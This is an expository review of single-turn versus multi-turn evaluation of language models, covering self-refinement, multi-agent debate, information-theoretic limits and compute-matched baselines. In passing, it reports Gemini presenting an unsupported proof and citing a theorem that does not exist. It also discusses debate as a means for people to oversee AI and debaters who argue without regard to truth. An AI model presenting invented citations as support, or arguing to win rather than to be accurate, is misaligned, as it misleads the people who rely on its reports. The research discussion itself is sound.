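# Single-turn and multi-turn evaluation of language models on expert reasoning tasks: when dialogue adds information

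## What single-turn and multi-turn tests measure

Researchers test how well a large language model can reason by giving it problems and grading its answers. In a single-turn evaluation, the model receives the whole task in one message, and the grader marks the final answer in its first reply, however long the model thinks before replying. In a multi-turn evaluation, the model receives more messages after its first reply, and the grader marks a later answer. Those messages may include a bare request to check the work, an error report from software, or a professor's remark that the second lemma is false.

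Multi-turn scores are often higher than single-turn scores, but it is hard to say what the difference means. This is hardest on expert tasks, because the people who can pose and grade them also know a great deal about the answers. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their own unpublished mathematical research, after trying many of them on the best public models. They wanted a clear protocol, so they gave each system one attempt at each question and did not reply to it or rerun the query. They expected that they could "coax the systems to produce better answers" by interacting with them.

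One question requires a single function that works for a whole family of cases. In some attempts, the model built a function that changed from case to case, which is a much easier problem with a well-known solution. A one-line reminder of the requirement might have corrected this, but it would have come from someone who already had a proof.

### One problem, posed once and then over several rounds

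In 1937 Stefan Kaczmarz proposed a way to solve a large system of linear equations: start from a guess, pick one equation, move the guess to the nearest point that satisfies it, and repeat. The modern version picks the equations at random. Mathematicians knew that the average of all the guesses gets within an error ε after a number of steps proportional to 1/ε, however awkward the system. Nobody had shown whether the last guess does as well. Dereziński and Dong (2026), in *How AI settled the complexity of the oldest SGD algorithm*, give an account of how they got the answer. (SGD, stochastic gradient descent, is the family of methods that developers use to train language models, and Kaczmarz's algorithm is its earliest known member.)

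They wrote one prompt that defined the algorithm, asked for a complete proof or a complete disproof, and ruled out partial progress. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 ran for 93 minutes and replied that it could not honestly provide either. Gemini Deep Think 3.1 ran for several hours and returned a claimed proof that rested on unsupported claims. Both models therefore failed the single-turn test. When the authors asked Gemini which result it was citing, it named a theorem that does not exist, and further questions made its output less coherent.

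Gemini's answer did contain something useful, because it recast the question as a bound on an operator of a kind studied in functional analysis, a branch of mathematics the authors did not know well. They gave ChatGPT a short document describing this and asked whether the bound held in a numerical simulation and whether it followed from the papers Gemini had named. ChatGPT found that the simulation supported the bound but the papers did not prove it. After further prompting, it produced its own proof, which showed that the last guess is as good as the average, up to a constant.

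The conversation produced a proof after a single message had failed to, but it is not clear which part of the conversation led to the proof. ChatGPT later sometimes proved the claim from prompts that left out Gemini's hint. Dereziński and Dong suggest chance, unannounced updates to the model, or memory of earlier chats as possible reasons.

An earlier dialogue on the same problem produced a weaker guarantee, a number of steps proportional to 1/ε^(4/3). The researchers first reduced the question by hand to an elementary inequality, then worked on it with ChatGPT Pro 5.1 and 5.2 over multiple rounds, pointing out errors and suggesting a change of direction when a method looked hopeless. The human reduction limited the result, since the model had achieved nearly everything the inequality allowed.

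### Turns and computation

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Thinking tokens are those a model generates while reasoning, before its final answer. Several methods use more tokens to seek a better answer from the same model. Repeated sampling draws several independent answers to the same question, and self-consistency adds a majority vote over them. In self-refinement, a model criticises and rewrites its own answer with no outside help. In debate, several model instances answer, read one another's answers and answer again.

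A harness is software that calls a model many times, checks its work and assembles one result. Liu (2026) uses the formula "agent = model + harness" in *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*. The harness in *ProofCouncil* (2026) passes a proof back and forth between an author role and a critic role. The system reached some solutions only after several rounds of criticism, but it often got stuck patching the same gap repeatedly.

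*PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026) classifies methods that call a model several times by what each call receives as input. If every call receives only the task, and a fixed rule such as a vote combines the answers, the method adds samples. If one long thread receives only its own earlier output, as in self-refinement, the method adds thinking. A method adds agents in a meaningful sense only when a call receives another thread's output. A debate among K instances over T rounds makes roughly K × T calls, so comparing it with one quick answer mixes the effect of dialogue with the effect of extra computation.

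The number of turns is a poor guide to how many tokens models generate in a test. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, capped every reply in their debates at 2,048 tokens, so three models giving an opening answer and then two rounds of discussion could write at most about 18,000 tokens in total. Huang (2026), in *Autonomous disproofs of the sum-product conjecture over ℝ with GPT-5.5 Pro*, held three-turn conversations with a single model, and in the successful runs the first turn alone used 62,500 thinking tokens on average.

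A run with no human follow-up can be even larger. The organisers of the second First Proof batch gave each system up to 24 hours with no human interaction after the input, according to *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026). *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) allows 72 hours and $300 for one attempt at an open problem.

The 72-hour run is a single turn if the tester counts only the message sent to the system and the result it returns, but not if the tester also counts the exchanges in between. During the run, the model repeatedly runs code and tries proofs in Lean, a programming language whose software checks mathematical proofs line by line, and reads the error messages that come back.

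### Who sends the next message

For interpreting a score it helps more to ask where each new message comes from, since the source limits what the message can contain.

| Sender of the next message | Typical set-up | What the message can bring |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | Self-refinement, or a fixed script that asks for a check | Another pass over the same evidence |
| Another copy of the model | Debate among identical models | Other attempts at the same problem |
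| A different model | Mixed debate, an outside critic | Ideas and knowledge from other training, sometimes other documents |
| A mechanical checker | Proof checker, compiler, test suite | A verdict on the attempt, often with the place where it fails |
| A user who reveals more of the task | A conversation in which requirements arrive piece by piece | Facts that belong to the question |
| An expert who knows or can judge the answer | Research collaboration, tutoring | Ideas, corrections, a choice among attempts |

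An answer key belongs in the last row even when a program applies it, because somebody must solve the problem before the key can exist. Lean, by contrast, can reject a bad proof even if nobody knows a good one.

In Huang's conversations, a script sent GPT-5.5 Pro three prompts, first for a plan, then for a full proof, then for a critical review. The task was to prove a recent theorem refuting a conjecture that, for any finite set of real numbers, either the sums or the products of its members must be nearly as numerous as possible. The second and third prompts didn't mention sums, products or the model's mistakes, so these dialogues belong in the top row. Seven of eight runs ended in a correct proof. The first prompt did reveal that the conjecture was false. Huang says that running separate attempts at a proof and a disproof would remove this hint but would take about twice the computation.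 In a public transcript, the same model reached the same theorem after a person supplied the proof of a related result and told it to use the same approach, so that conversation belongs in the bottom row.

A different model may also have evidence that the recipient lacks. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues had two models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story, in front of a judge who could not read the story. Model judges chose correctly 76% of the time and human judges 88%, compared with 48% and 60% when they saw only the question and the possible answers. Researchers also call this debate, but here the debaters were trying to persuade a judge who lacked the text they had, so the results are weak evidence about whether models that all see the same information gain from talking to each other.

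Messages in real projects come from different kinds of senders. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026) records roughly 48 hours of work on the First Proof questions by a human dispatcher, two instances of Claude, and a different system, Codex, which served as verifier. Each message in that project has to be classified separately, since no single label fits the whole project.

A model can also fail with an expert's guidance. Liu reports that GPT-6 Astra with expert guidance found no new proof of the Hartshorne conjecture, a result in algebraic geometry, while Pharos, a harness that Liu's group runs on the same model, found one in 20 hours without guidance. A 20-hour run uses a lot of computation, so this is only weak evidence against guidance, but it does show that a lack of expert messages is not always why a model fails.

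### Self-refinement and debate in 2023

Both methods took their current form in the spring of 2023. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) used one model to write a draft, give feedback on it, and revise it using that feedback, with all earlier drafts and comments in its context. The loop stopped when the feedback indicated that the work was done, or after four rounds. The average gain across seven tasks was about 20 percentage points. When rewriting reviews to reverse their sentiment, the model scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and zero with none.

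"Self-Refine" tested three models that critiqued and revised their own answers. This helped on other tasks, but the gains on school math word problems were 0, 0.2 and 0.2 points. ChatGPT gained little because its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain rose to five points or more when an outside source told the model which answers were wrong.

Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, had several copies of a model answer separately, then showed each copy the others' solutions and asked for an update. In an example about a treasure chest, one copy counted 225 gems and another 595. The first copy changed its answer to 560 after one round of reading and to the correct 595 after another. On grade-school problems, three copies debating for two rounds scored 85%, against 77% for a single answer, 75%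 for a single model reflecting on its answer, and 81% for a majority vote. On some problems, every copy began with a wrong answer but the group still ended with the right one, which a vote over the opening answers could not do. Du and colleagues acknowledged that debate requires more computation.

### Three readings of a higher score

A model can score higher on a multi-turn test because it did more computation, because it received more information, or because someone who could recognise a right answer chose among its attempts. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) re-examined the early results and found an example of each.

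Selection by the answer key explained the largest gains from revision. Earlier researchers had used the key to decide when to stop revising, so the model never changed a correct answer and got another try at every wrong one. Under that rule, GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, rose from 75.8% to 89.7%. When Huang and colleagues removed the key and let the model decide for itself, accuracy fell to 41.8% after two rounds of revision. Each question has five options, so a model that guessed blindly among those not yet ruled out would fix half of its errors in two tries. That alone would raise accuracy to about 88%, so almost all of the apparent self-correction could have come from the key.

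Extra computation explained debate's gain over a single answer. On the full set of 1,319 grade-school problems, where Du and colleagues had used 100, three copies of a model debating for two rounds scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a plain vote over nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

Added information explains a gain reported on a writing task in which the model must include a long list of given concepts in its text. Madaan and colleagues had reported that self-refinement raised the score from 44.0 to 67.0. Huang and colleagues noticed that the feedback prompt told the model more about the task than the opening prompt had. When they moved those instructions to the opening prompt, the first draft scored 81.8, and refinement lowered the score to 75.1. In the table's terms, what had been called self-correction was a user revealing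 more of the task.

The Kaczmarz proof is consistent with all of these explanations. The later rounds gave ChatGPT more time. Gemini supplied an operator bound that ChatGPT had not produced in its first 93 minutes. Dereziński and Dong picked that bound out of an otherwise unusable answer, which took some judgement about what a proof would need. A batch of fresh single-turn attempts, made before anyone passed on the hint, would have helped to separate these explanations.

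All four models that Huang and colleagues tested got worse when they reviewed their answers without an answer key or outside help. They could not identify which of their answers were wrong. GPT-4's accuracy on the grade-school problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round of review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, and when it switched, it was more likely to change a correct answer to a wrong one than the reverse.

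That finding was about 2023 models and may not hold for newer ones. In the sum-product runs, GPT-5.5 Pro used its review turn to repair minor issues in proofs that were already mostly correct. In the one run that failed, it identified the gap and did not present the argument as finished. But no comparison run used the same number of tokens in one long turn, so more uninterrupted thinking might have achieved the same results without the review prompt.

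## What a dialogue can add in theory

The review prompt in Huang's sum-product runs contained no mathematics, so it seems natural to say that it gave GPT-5.5 Pro no information. Claude Shannon's information theory makes that idea exact by measuring uncertainty in bits. Someone who knows nothing about a question with four equally likely answers has two bits of uncertainty, because two yes-or-no questions would identify the answer. The mutual information between a message X and the answer Y is the average amount by which reading the message reduces that uncertainty, written I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H is the uncertainty. A hint that rules out two of the four options provides one bit of information.

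A summary of the message, or the result of any computation that uses only the message, cannot have more mutual information with the answer than the message itself has. This is the data processing inequality. For example, software that uses only the pixels of a blurred photograph can make a number plate easier to read, but it cannot add information about the number.

Tran and Kiela (2026) argue in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* that messages between agents cannot contain more information about the answer than the context a single model can read. The agents write their messages from that context, which includes the single model's own earlier reasoning.

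The same holds for error rates. If the last step of a multi-agent system reads the messages and picks an answer, a single reader of C could write those messages itself, exactly as the agents would have, and apply the same last step. It would be wrong equally often, so the best possible reader of C makes errors no more often than the best possible reader of M.

Tran and Kiela present this as an argument about systems with equal thinking-token budgets, but the proof doesn't limit tokens, so the single reader may have to produce all the text that the agents would have produced. The proof also assumes that the messages come only from C, but a model with different training may contribute a fact that is in neither the question nor the first model's memory.

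Tran and Kiela do discuss another gap, that real models read long contexts badly. The inequality compares the messages with the full context, not with the part of it that a model actually uses. Several agents that each sort through part of a long document might therefore produce something more useful than one model that reads all of it badly. They predict that a single model leads when the context is clean and that its lead shrinks as the context gets noisier.

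### Agents who share all their evidence

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi distinguishes shared evidence, which every agent receives, from private evidence, which only one agent receives. If all the private evidence together adds no information about the answer beyond the shared evidence, then the transcript of the discussion adds none either, whatever the protocol or number of rounds. The proof needs only the data processing inequality, because the agents build the transcript from their evidence and from random choices independent of the answer. A debate among copies of one model that all read the same exam question meets this condition.

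The words "taken together" matter because a message can be uninformative on its own but necessary for the answer. In one of the paper's examples, three agents each hold a private bit, 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is the sum of the bits modulo 2, which is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. An agent that knows only its own bit can do no better than guess. Learning a second bit doesn't help, because the missing bit still makes odd and even equally likely, but learning the third determines the answer. A researcher who scored the messages one at a time would wrongly conclude that the first was worthless.

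### When the question already determines the answer

These theorems are correct, but in mathematics they rule out too much. A well-posed mathematical question determines its answer, so a reader with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty left for a later message to reduce. Shannon's measure therefore assigns a value of zero to both a bare request to check the work and a complete, correct proof from a professor, and so cannot be used to distinguish tutoring from idle talk.

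On such a task, a dialogue can add something only for a reasoner with limited computation. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi accepts this. The proposition about shared evidence applies to ideal readers, and it does not imply that debate scores lower than self-consistency when both use the same number of tokens. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) lists the rule that deterministic processing cannot increase information as one of three apparent paradoxes of information theory, and attributes the problem to the assumption that the observer has unlimited computing power.

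*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) replaces the ideal reader with one who can carry out only a set of prediction methods, V. The usable information in a message is how much better the best method in V predicts the answer with the message than the best method in V does without it. If V contains every possible method, usable information equals Shannon's mutual information.

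One of their examples is a message encrypted with RSA, a standard cipher, where the reader has the public key. With unlimited time the reader could recover the plain text, so the encrypted and plain versions have the same mutual information with anything one might want to predict. But a reader who understands English but cannot break codes learns almost nothing from the encrypted version. Decryption therefore increases usable information through computation alone, whereas by the data processing inequality, computation alone cannot increase Shannon's mutual information.

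How useful a message is depends on the reader. As a smaller example, suppose someone is asked for the smaller prime factor of 8,051. The number determines the answer, so the message "try 83" adds no Shannon information. It still gives the whole answer to a person who has time for one long division, because 8,051 is 83 × 97, but it doesn't help a computer that factors the number in a microsecond.

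Gemini's hint in the Kaczmarz problem had this kind of value, because it only restated a question ChatGPT had already been given. Measuring such a hint requires estimating the usable information it adds to the text the model already has. This is a conditional version of the quantity that *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) also describes. The hint's value depends on the model and on how long the model is allowed to think, so a hint that helps one model may be useless to another.

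A dialogue that adds usable information isn't necessarily the better use of computation, because a model can also create such information by thinking for longer. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) models this trade-off by giving each agent a fixed window of tokens, so everything the agent reads leaves it less room to think. If the window holds 2,000 tokens, the question takes 200, and four other agents each send a 400-token message, the agent has 200 tokens left for its own reasoning. It would have 1,800 if it read only the question.

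Accuracy can drop sharply as the space left in the context window shrinks. In their measurements, it stays near zero until there is space for a whole solution, then rises steeply and levels off. Messages help only if they raise the accuracy the agent could reach with unlimited space by more than the lost space lowers it. Self-refinement also uses space to reread a draft, without the benefit of a vote. The lost space matters much less when the window is large.

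### Checking more than one can solve

A limited reader can also gain from a message it could not have written but can check. For example, finding the factors of 8,051 takes some searching, but checking that 83 times 97 equals 8,051 takes seconds. Complexity theorists study the gap between finding and checking an answer through interactive proofs, in which a verifier with little computing power questions a powerful prover it does not trust.

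*AI safety via debate* (2018) proposes that people supervise AI systems by judging debates between them, and uses complexity theory to estimate which questions a judge could answer this way. Working alone, a judge whose running time grows only as a polynomial in the length of the question can answer questions in the class P. A judge who is given a solution to check can answer those in NP. If two opponents argue over many turns and both play perfectly, the judge can answer those in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with polynomial memory but possibly exponential time, such as finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of moves.

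Counting the primes below a 30-digit number shows how this can work. The judge cannot count them. One debater, Alice, states the total and a count for each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to the total. If the total is wrong, at least one of the halves is wrong too, and the other debater, Bob, points to it. They repeat this with the half Bob chose. After about 100 splits, a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. A false total leads to a mistake the judge can see, so Alice does best to state the true total at the start.

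Two papers address how much work the debaters and the judge must do. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives protocols in which the debater with the correct answer has the advantage even when its computation is limited. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), the judge needs to look at only a small part of the transcript, and the number of bits it needs grows with the logarithm of the question's length.

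All of these guarantees need a last step that the judge can check, because rivalry between the debaters is not enough on its own. Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, study a judge who can treat the debaters' claims only as evidence of varying reliability. Debaters who care only about winning may both send messages unrelated to the truth. The judge then does best to ignore them, and neither debater can gain by behaving differently. This is a worst case, and Chen and colleagues note that it is compatible with the experiments of Khan and colleagues, where debate helped the judge.

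### The level-expectation result

In the kind of debate that Du and colleagues introduced, a vote over the final answers decides the outcome, and nobody checks a last step. *Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) models this as a process similar to drawing coloured balls from an urn. Each agent's belief is a list of positive numbers, one for each possible answer, which are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution. The agent gives an answer with probability proportional to that answer's number. After each round, the agent adds one to an answer's number for every agent that gave that answer, including itself.

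Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each sees all five responses. Each agent starts with a weight of 6 on the right answer and 4 on the wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 60%. It then adds 1 to an answer's weight for each agent that gave that answer. On average, three of the five agents will be right, which moves the weights to 9 and 6, still 60%. If all five are right, the weights become 11 and 4, or 73%, and if all five are wrong, they become 6 and 9, or 40%. Averaged over all outcomes by their likelihood, the probability stays at exactly 60%, and the same calculation applies to every later round. A process like this, whose expected next value always equals its present value, is called a martingale.

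If five agents answer independently and each is right 60% of the time, a majority vote is right 68.3% of the time. In this example, adding a round of debate before the vote doubles the number of model calls and lowers the vote's accuracy to 67.5%, because the agents' answers are no longer independent once they have all seen the same opening answers.

Voting helps only if the agents are accurate enough. If each agent were right only 40% of the time on a question with two options, the majority of five would be right 32% of the time. When there are more options, the right answer can win with less than half the votes. Choi and colleagues prove that a vote among enough agents almost always succeeds if the agents are even slightly more likely to give the right answer than any other single answer.

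The level result depends on two assumptions. An agent's belief in the right answer must equal the average belief of the agents it listens to, which is true of identical copies that all see the same answers. The agents must also count answers and ignore the reasons for them. In the treasure-chest example, a careful calculation that gives 595 gems and a careless one that gives 225 would influence the other agents equally. The model therefore leaves out the main reason to expect debate to work, which is that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones.

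Later theories add this back in different ways. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) have agents state their confidence and give confident answers more weight. Expected accuracy then rises from round to round if more confident answers are more likely to be right. The paper also selects a more varied set of opening answers, which makes the right one more likely to be present but leaves expected accuracy level in later rounds. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) adds a private critique to each agent's update, and accuracy tends to rise if the critique favours the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) contrasts the result that expected accuracy stays level with a theory by Hu and colleagues, who treat debate as inference about a hidden concept and prove that, under their assumptions, it beats a vote on the opening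 answers.

These results do not contradict one another, because they make different assumptions about how a model reacts to what it reads. No theorem can show which assumption fits a given model. Choi and colleagues also show that their level result no longer holds under a rule that makes any agent that gives the right answer keep it permanently. This rule requires an answer key, as the early studies of self-correction did.

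### Evidence that fades from round to round

Shin (2026), in *The Reasoning Trap*, derives a decline instead of a constant value, but for a different quantity, the mutual information between the evidence agents receive at the start and what they write in each round. The evidence might be passages from scientific papers that the agents use to judge a claim. If the agents write each round using only the previous round's text, the data processing inequality applies at every step, so the text can lose information about the evidence but cannot regain it.

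The bound requires that the same model take every step, that the evidence appear only once, that each step depend only on the one before it, and that the protocol combine the agents' outputs symmetrically. Voting is an extreme case of the loss, because a verdict with three possible values carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, however much evidence the agents began with.

The bound concerns whether the agents' reasoning stays tied to its sources, not whether their answers are accurate. A one-word verdict can be correct even though it leaves out nearly all the evidence. The connection to sources matters to an expert who has to check an argument, but much less to a grader who compares a final number with an answer key.

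A protocol can easily avoid this bound by showing the evidence again in every round, and the prompt that Choi and colleagues used in their debates does repeat the whole question each time. Shin proves that if a protocol keeps all the earlier text and adds new text written with the evidence in view, the information about the evidence cannot fall.

Shin suggests that long private reasoning by a single model suffers from the same erosion. That seems doubtful for models as people normally run them, because the prompt usually stays in context while the model reasons, so later steps can draw on the evidence directly.

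### When a round of revision helps and when it hurts

The theories of debate leave open how often a round corrects a wrong answer and how often it spoils a right one. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi works out what follows if both rates stay constant. Call the accuracy before the round p, the chance that a round puts a wrong agent right a, and the chance that it leads a right agent astray b. The expected change in accuracy is then

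(1 − p) × a − p × b.

On average, a round helps when p is below a / (a + b), has no net effect when p equals it, and hurts when p is above it.

If a is 0.3 and b is 0.1, a round is three times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, and the threshold is 0.3 / 0.4, or 75%.

| Accuracy before the round | Gain from wrong answers put right | Loss from right answers spoiled | Change |
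|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% × 0.3 = 12 points | 60% × 0.1 = 6 points | +6 points |
| 75% | 25% × 0.3 = 7.5 points | 75% × 0.1 = 7.5 points | 0 |
| 80% | 20% × 0.3 = 6 points | 80% × 0.1 = 8 points | −2 points |

The more accurate group gets worse because it has fewer wrong answers to fix and more right ones to spoil. Further rounds bring both groups closer to 75%, and their starting accuracy affects only how long this takes. The less accurate group goes from 60% to 66% and then 69.6%, while the more accurate group goes from 80% to 78% and then 76.8%.

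Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, found the same formula for a single model that revises its own answers. They estimated the two rates from one round of revision and used them to predict accuracy over five rounds. The predictions were close to the measured accuracy across a range of models and tests. If an outside judge stops the model from abandoning right answers, b is zero and accuracy climbs towards 100%.

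The formula helps explain why GPT-4's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 91.5% and then 89.0% in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Constant rates of about 0.32 for fixing a wrong answer and 0.06 for spoiling a right one would produce those figures. On that reading, GPT-4 was more than five times as likely to fix a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but its accuracy still fell because it started well above its threshold of about 85%. This does not test the formula, because three accuracy figures are just enough to calculate the two rates.

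Constant rates are a simplification. Errors that survive two rounds are probably harder to fix than those corrected earlier, and an agent in a debate is likely to respond differently when four others contradict it than when one does.

Changed answers are also weak evidence of persuasion. An agent that ignores its peers and answers again from scratch, with 60% accuracy each time, will turn 60% of its wrong answers into right ones and 40% of its right answers into wrong ones. This gives a threshold of 60%, the same as its accuracy. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi therefore requires a control run without communication before anyone attributes changed answers to debate.

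### Three routes to a real gain

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi names three conditions under which communication can raise accuracy: private evidence, an outside checker, and models whose errors differ. The paper calls them candidates because the nine studies it re-examines do not establish any of them as a reliable source of gains.

The proposition about shared evidence does not apply when agents hold private evidence, because one agent can tell another something that the other had no way to work out. This helps only if the agents mention what they know. If an answer depends on ten private facts and each has an independent 80% chance of coming up in the discussion, all ten will come up in only about 11% of discussions. Even then, an agent still has to combine them correctly. On a mathematical problem, the private item is more often an idea or a known proof than a fact about the world, and in that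 case its value has to be measured as usable information.

An outside checker changes both revision rates. Suppose it screens each proposed change and accepts 90% of those from wrong to right but only 10% of those from right to wrong. The rates of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.27 and 0.01, and the threshold rises from 75% to 96%. A group with 80% accuracy, which lost 2 percentage points in a round without the checker, now gains 4.6. Even a poor checker can help this group if it still accepts 90% of the good changes and no more than two-thirds of the bad ones.

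The checker, rather than the conversation, may account for all of the gain. A model would also improve if it generated many independent answers and submitted only those the checker accepted. A fair comparison must therefore give the single-turn method the same checker.

Voting works better when models make different errors. When agents tend to fail on the same questions, adding more of them soon stops helping. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, five agents are equivalent to about 1.7 independent ones, and no number of agents is equivalent to more than two. These figures come from a formula used by both Sajjadi Mohammadabadi and Nguyen et al. Errors may be less correlated between models from different developers. Chen et al. paired different models to find mistakes in GPT-4's responses and calculated that, if a perfect judge sided with whichever model was right, the pairs would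 make 18% to 77% fewer errors than their better member alone.

No real judge is perfect, so those figures are an upper limit. A vote among different models can also achieve part of this gain without the models reading each other's answers. Discussion adds more only if models are more likely to switch to a better argument than to a worse one, and pressure to agree works against this. Chen and colleagues prove that filtering out disagreements can leave a judge worse off than the full exchange would, but never better off.

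## How the computation of the two methods is counted

A debate can score higher than a single answer even when the discussion lowers accuracy. In Huang and colleagues' test on grade-school problems, a vote over nine independent answers scored 11.5 points higher than a single answer, but a debate with the same number of replies scored 5.2 points lower than the vote. Someone who compared the debate only with the single answer would have seen a 6.3-point gain and missed the loss from discussion.

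Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses a debate's lead over a quick answer as the sum of two parts. The first is how much the best method without communication would beat the quick answer if it had the debate's budget. The second is how much the debate beats that method, which is negative if the debate does worse. Extra computation usually helps, so the total can be positive even when communication makes the answers worse. Nobody knows the best method without communication, so a vote is only a stand-in for it. PACE (Parity-Aware Compute Evaluation) is a set of rules for choosing a fair stand-in.

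### Six resources

PACE logs six resources for each method:

- Thinking tokens, summed over all calls.
- Total tokens, which also include the prompts, the answers and everything the model rereads.
- Money spent on the calls.
- Elapsed time, either as the summed length of all calls or as the wait for the longest chain of calls that depend on one another.
- Independent samples. A debate among three agents has only its three opening answers, however many rounds it runs.
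- Calls to tools and checkers, such as a search engine or a test suite.

The researcher chooses which resources to match before looking at the results, and compares each one separately. If a resource wasn't measured, the researcher leaves it blank in the log, because a zero would look like a measurement. None of the nine published studies that Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined controlled elapsed time, so they can't show whether agents working in parallel reach a given accuracy sooner.

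Tools are easy to overlook when counting computation. In one of the nine studies, by Jwalapuram and colleagues, a hand-designed team of agents scored 96.5% on a benchmark, compared with 57.0% for a vote over five answers from a single agent. The team had specialised tools and checkers that the single agent lacked, and these probably explain much of the difference.

A log of the final test also omits the computation used to find a good design. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi simulated a researcher who tries 20 debate designs on 100 practice questions and keeps the best, when none of them is actually better than the baseline. The chosen design's practice score overstated its advantage by 6.9 points on average. The researcher falsely claimed a gain in 24.6% of runs when relying on that score, compared with 2.0% when retesting the design on new questions. Including the search raised the total computation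 to 5.8 times that of the final test.

### Baselines and the rule of inference

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi sorts baselines into four categories. Category A is a single pass. Category B combines several independent samples, usually by a vote, without checking that they use the same amount of resources as the debate. In Category C, researchers enforce a common limit on a named resource, such as thinking tokens, calls or dollars. Category D is a full curve of accuracy against resource use, which shows how accurate the simpler method is when it uses as much as the debate did.

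The categories describe how a comparison was set up, and a category with a later letter isn't always a stronger test. A Category B vote can use too little computation for the comparison to be fair. The multi-agent systems that Jwalapuram and colleagues tested typically used about eight times as much computation as a single answer, and still 1.6 times as much as a five-answer vote.

A comparison can show a gain from debate only if the baseline used at least as much of the chosen resource as the debate did. It rules out a gain if some baseline performed as well as the debate without using more of that resource.

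In an invented example from the paper, a debate scores 70% using 3,600 tokens per question, while a single pass scores 60% using 500. The debate therefore uses about seven times as many tokens. A vote over three samples scores 68% using 1,500 tokens, and the debate's two-point lead over it could come from discussion or from the extra 2,100 tokens. When voting also uses 3,600 tokens, it scores 72%, so the debate shows no gain over voting at the same token count.

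An advantage of the rule is that the two methods needn't use exactly the same amount of computation. Choi and colleagues took a vote over the debaters' opening answers, which are part of the debate, so the vote can't use more computation than the full debate. If the vote scores as well, the discussion has gained nothing, and the computation doesn't need to be counted any more precisely.

Positive claims are harder to establish. A debate that beats a vote using the same amount of computation might still do worse than another method without communication, such as one long chain of thought. Of the 516 multi-agent configurations in the nine studies, 109 beat only baselines that used less computation or whose computation was unclear, so the rule is inconclusive for them.

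It also doesn't account for noise in the scores. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi compared a debate with the voting curve on 250 questions, the 95% interval for the difference was ten percentage points wide.

### What rereading costs

Counting calls understates the cost of a debate, because agents read one another's replies and reading uses tokens too. Suppose K agents debate for T rounds, counting the opening answers as a round. They make K × T calls, each of which includes the question and produces a reply. In every round after the opening one, each of the K agents also reads the latest replies of the other K − 1. If r is the reply's share of the tokens in an ordinary single call, the debate uses as many tokens as k independent samples, where

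k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r.

If three agents answer a 200-token question over three rounds with 800-token replies, r is 0.8. The question and reply take 1,000 tokens in each of the nine calls, or 9,000 in total. In the two later rounds, each agent also receives two 800-token replies as input, which adds 9,600 tokens across both rounds. The total is 18,600 tokens, as many as 18.6 independent samples use.

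Huang and colleagues tested a debate of this form, so their nine-answer vote probably used far fewer tokens than the debate it beat. This makes their negative result about debate stronger.

The number of tokens used for rereading grows with roughly the square of the number of agents. Five agents with the same question and reply lengths would use as many tokens as 47 samples. The total also depends on how much each agent rereads. If all three agents in the smaller debate reread the whole transcript in every round, including their own replies, the debate uses as many tokens as 30.6 samples instead of 18.6. When the question is long and the replies are short, r is small and counting calls is nearly accurate.

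Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends measuring tokens directly because the counts that servers report can omit text stored from earlier calls. In the paper's experiment, five-agent debates averaged 19,571 tokens per question and a single sample averaged 874, so a vote needed about 22 samples to use as many tokens as a debate. The planned pool of 16 samples was too small, and it was later extended to 24.

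The computation of the two methods can be compared in tokens or by other measures. The table counts the three-agent debate in several ways. The money row assumes that reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one.

| Resource held equal | What the debate uses | Independent samples allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | 3 opening answers | 3 |
| Tokens written | 7,200 | 9 |
| Money | As much as writing 10,050 tokens | 11.8 |
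| Total tokens | 18,600 | 18.6 |
| Elapsed time | Three rounds, one after another | As many as the hardware can run in that time |

A debate that beats a vote over three samples may well lose to a vote over 18, and a paper could describe either comparison as having a matched budget, depending on how it counts computation.

### Budgets that models do not follow

It is difficult to hold a resource equal across methods. Tran and Kiela gave single models and teams the same thinking-token budget, but for Google's Gemini 2.5 models this setting is officially a guide, not a hard limit. When they requested 100 tokens from Gemini 2.5 Pro, they logged an average of 84 for the single model and between 219 and 406 for the various teams.

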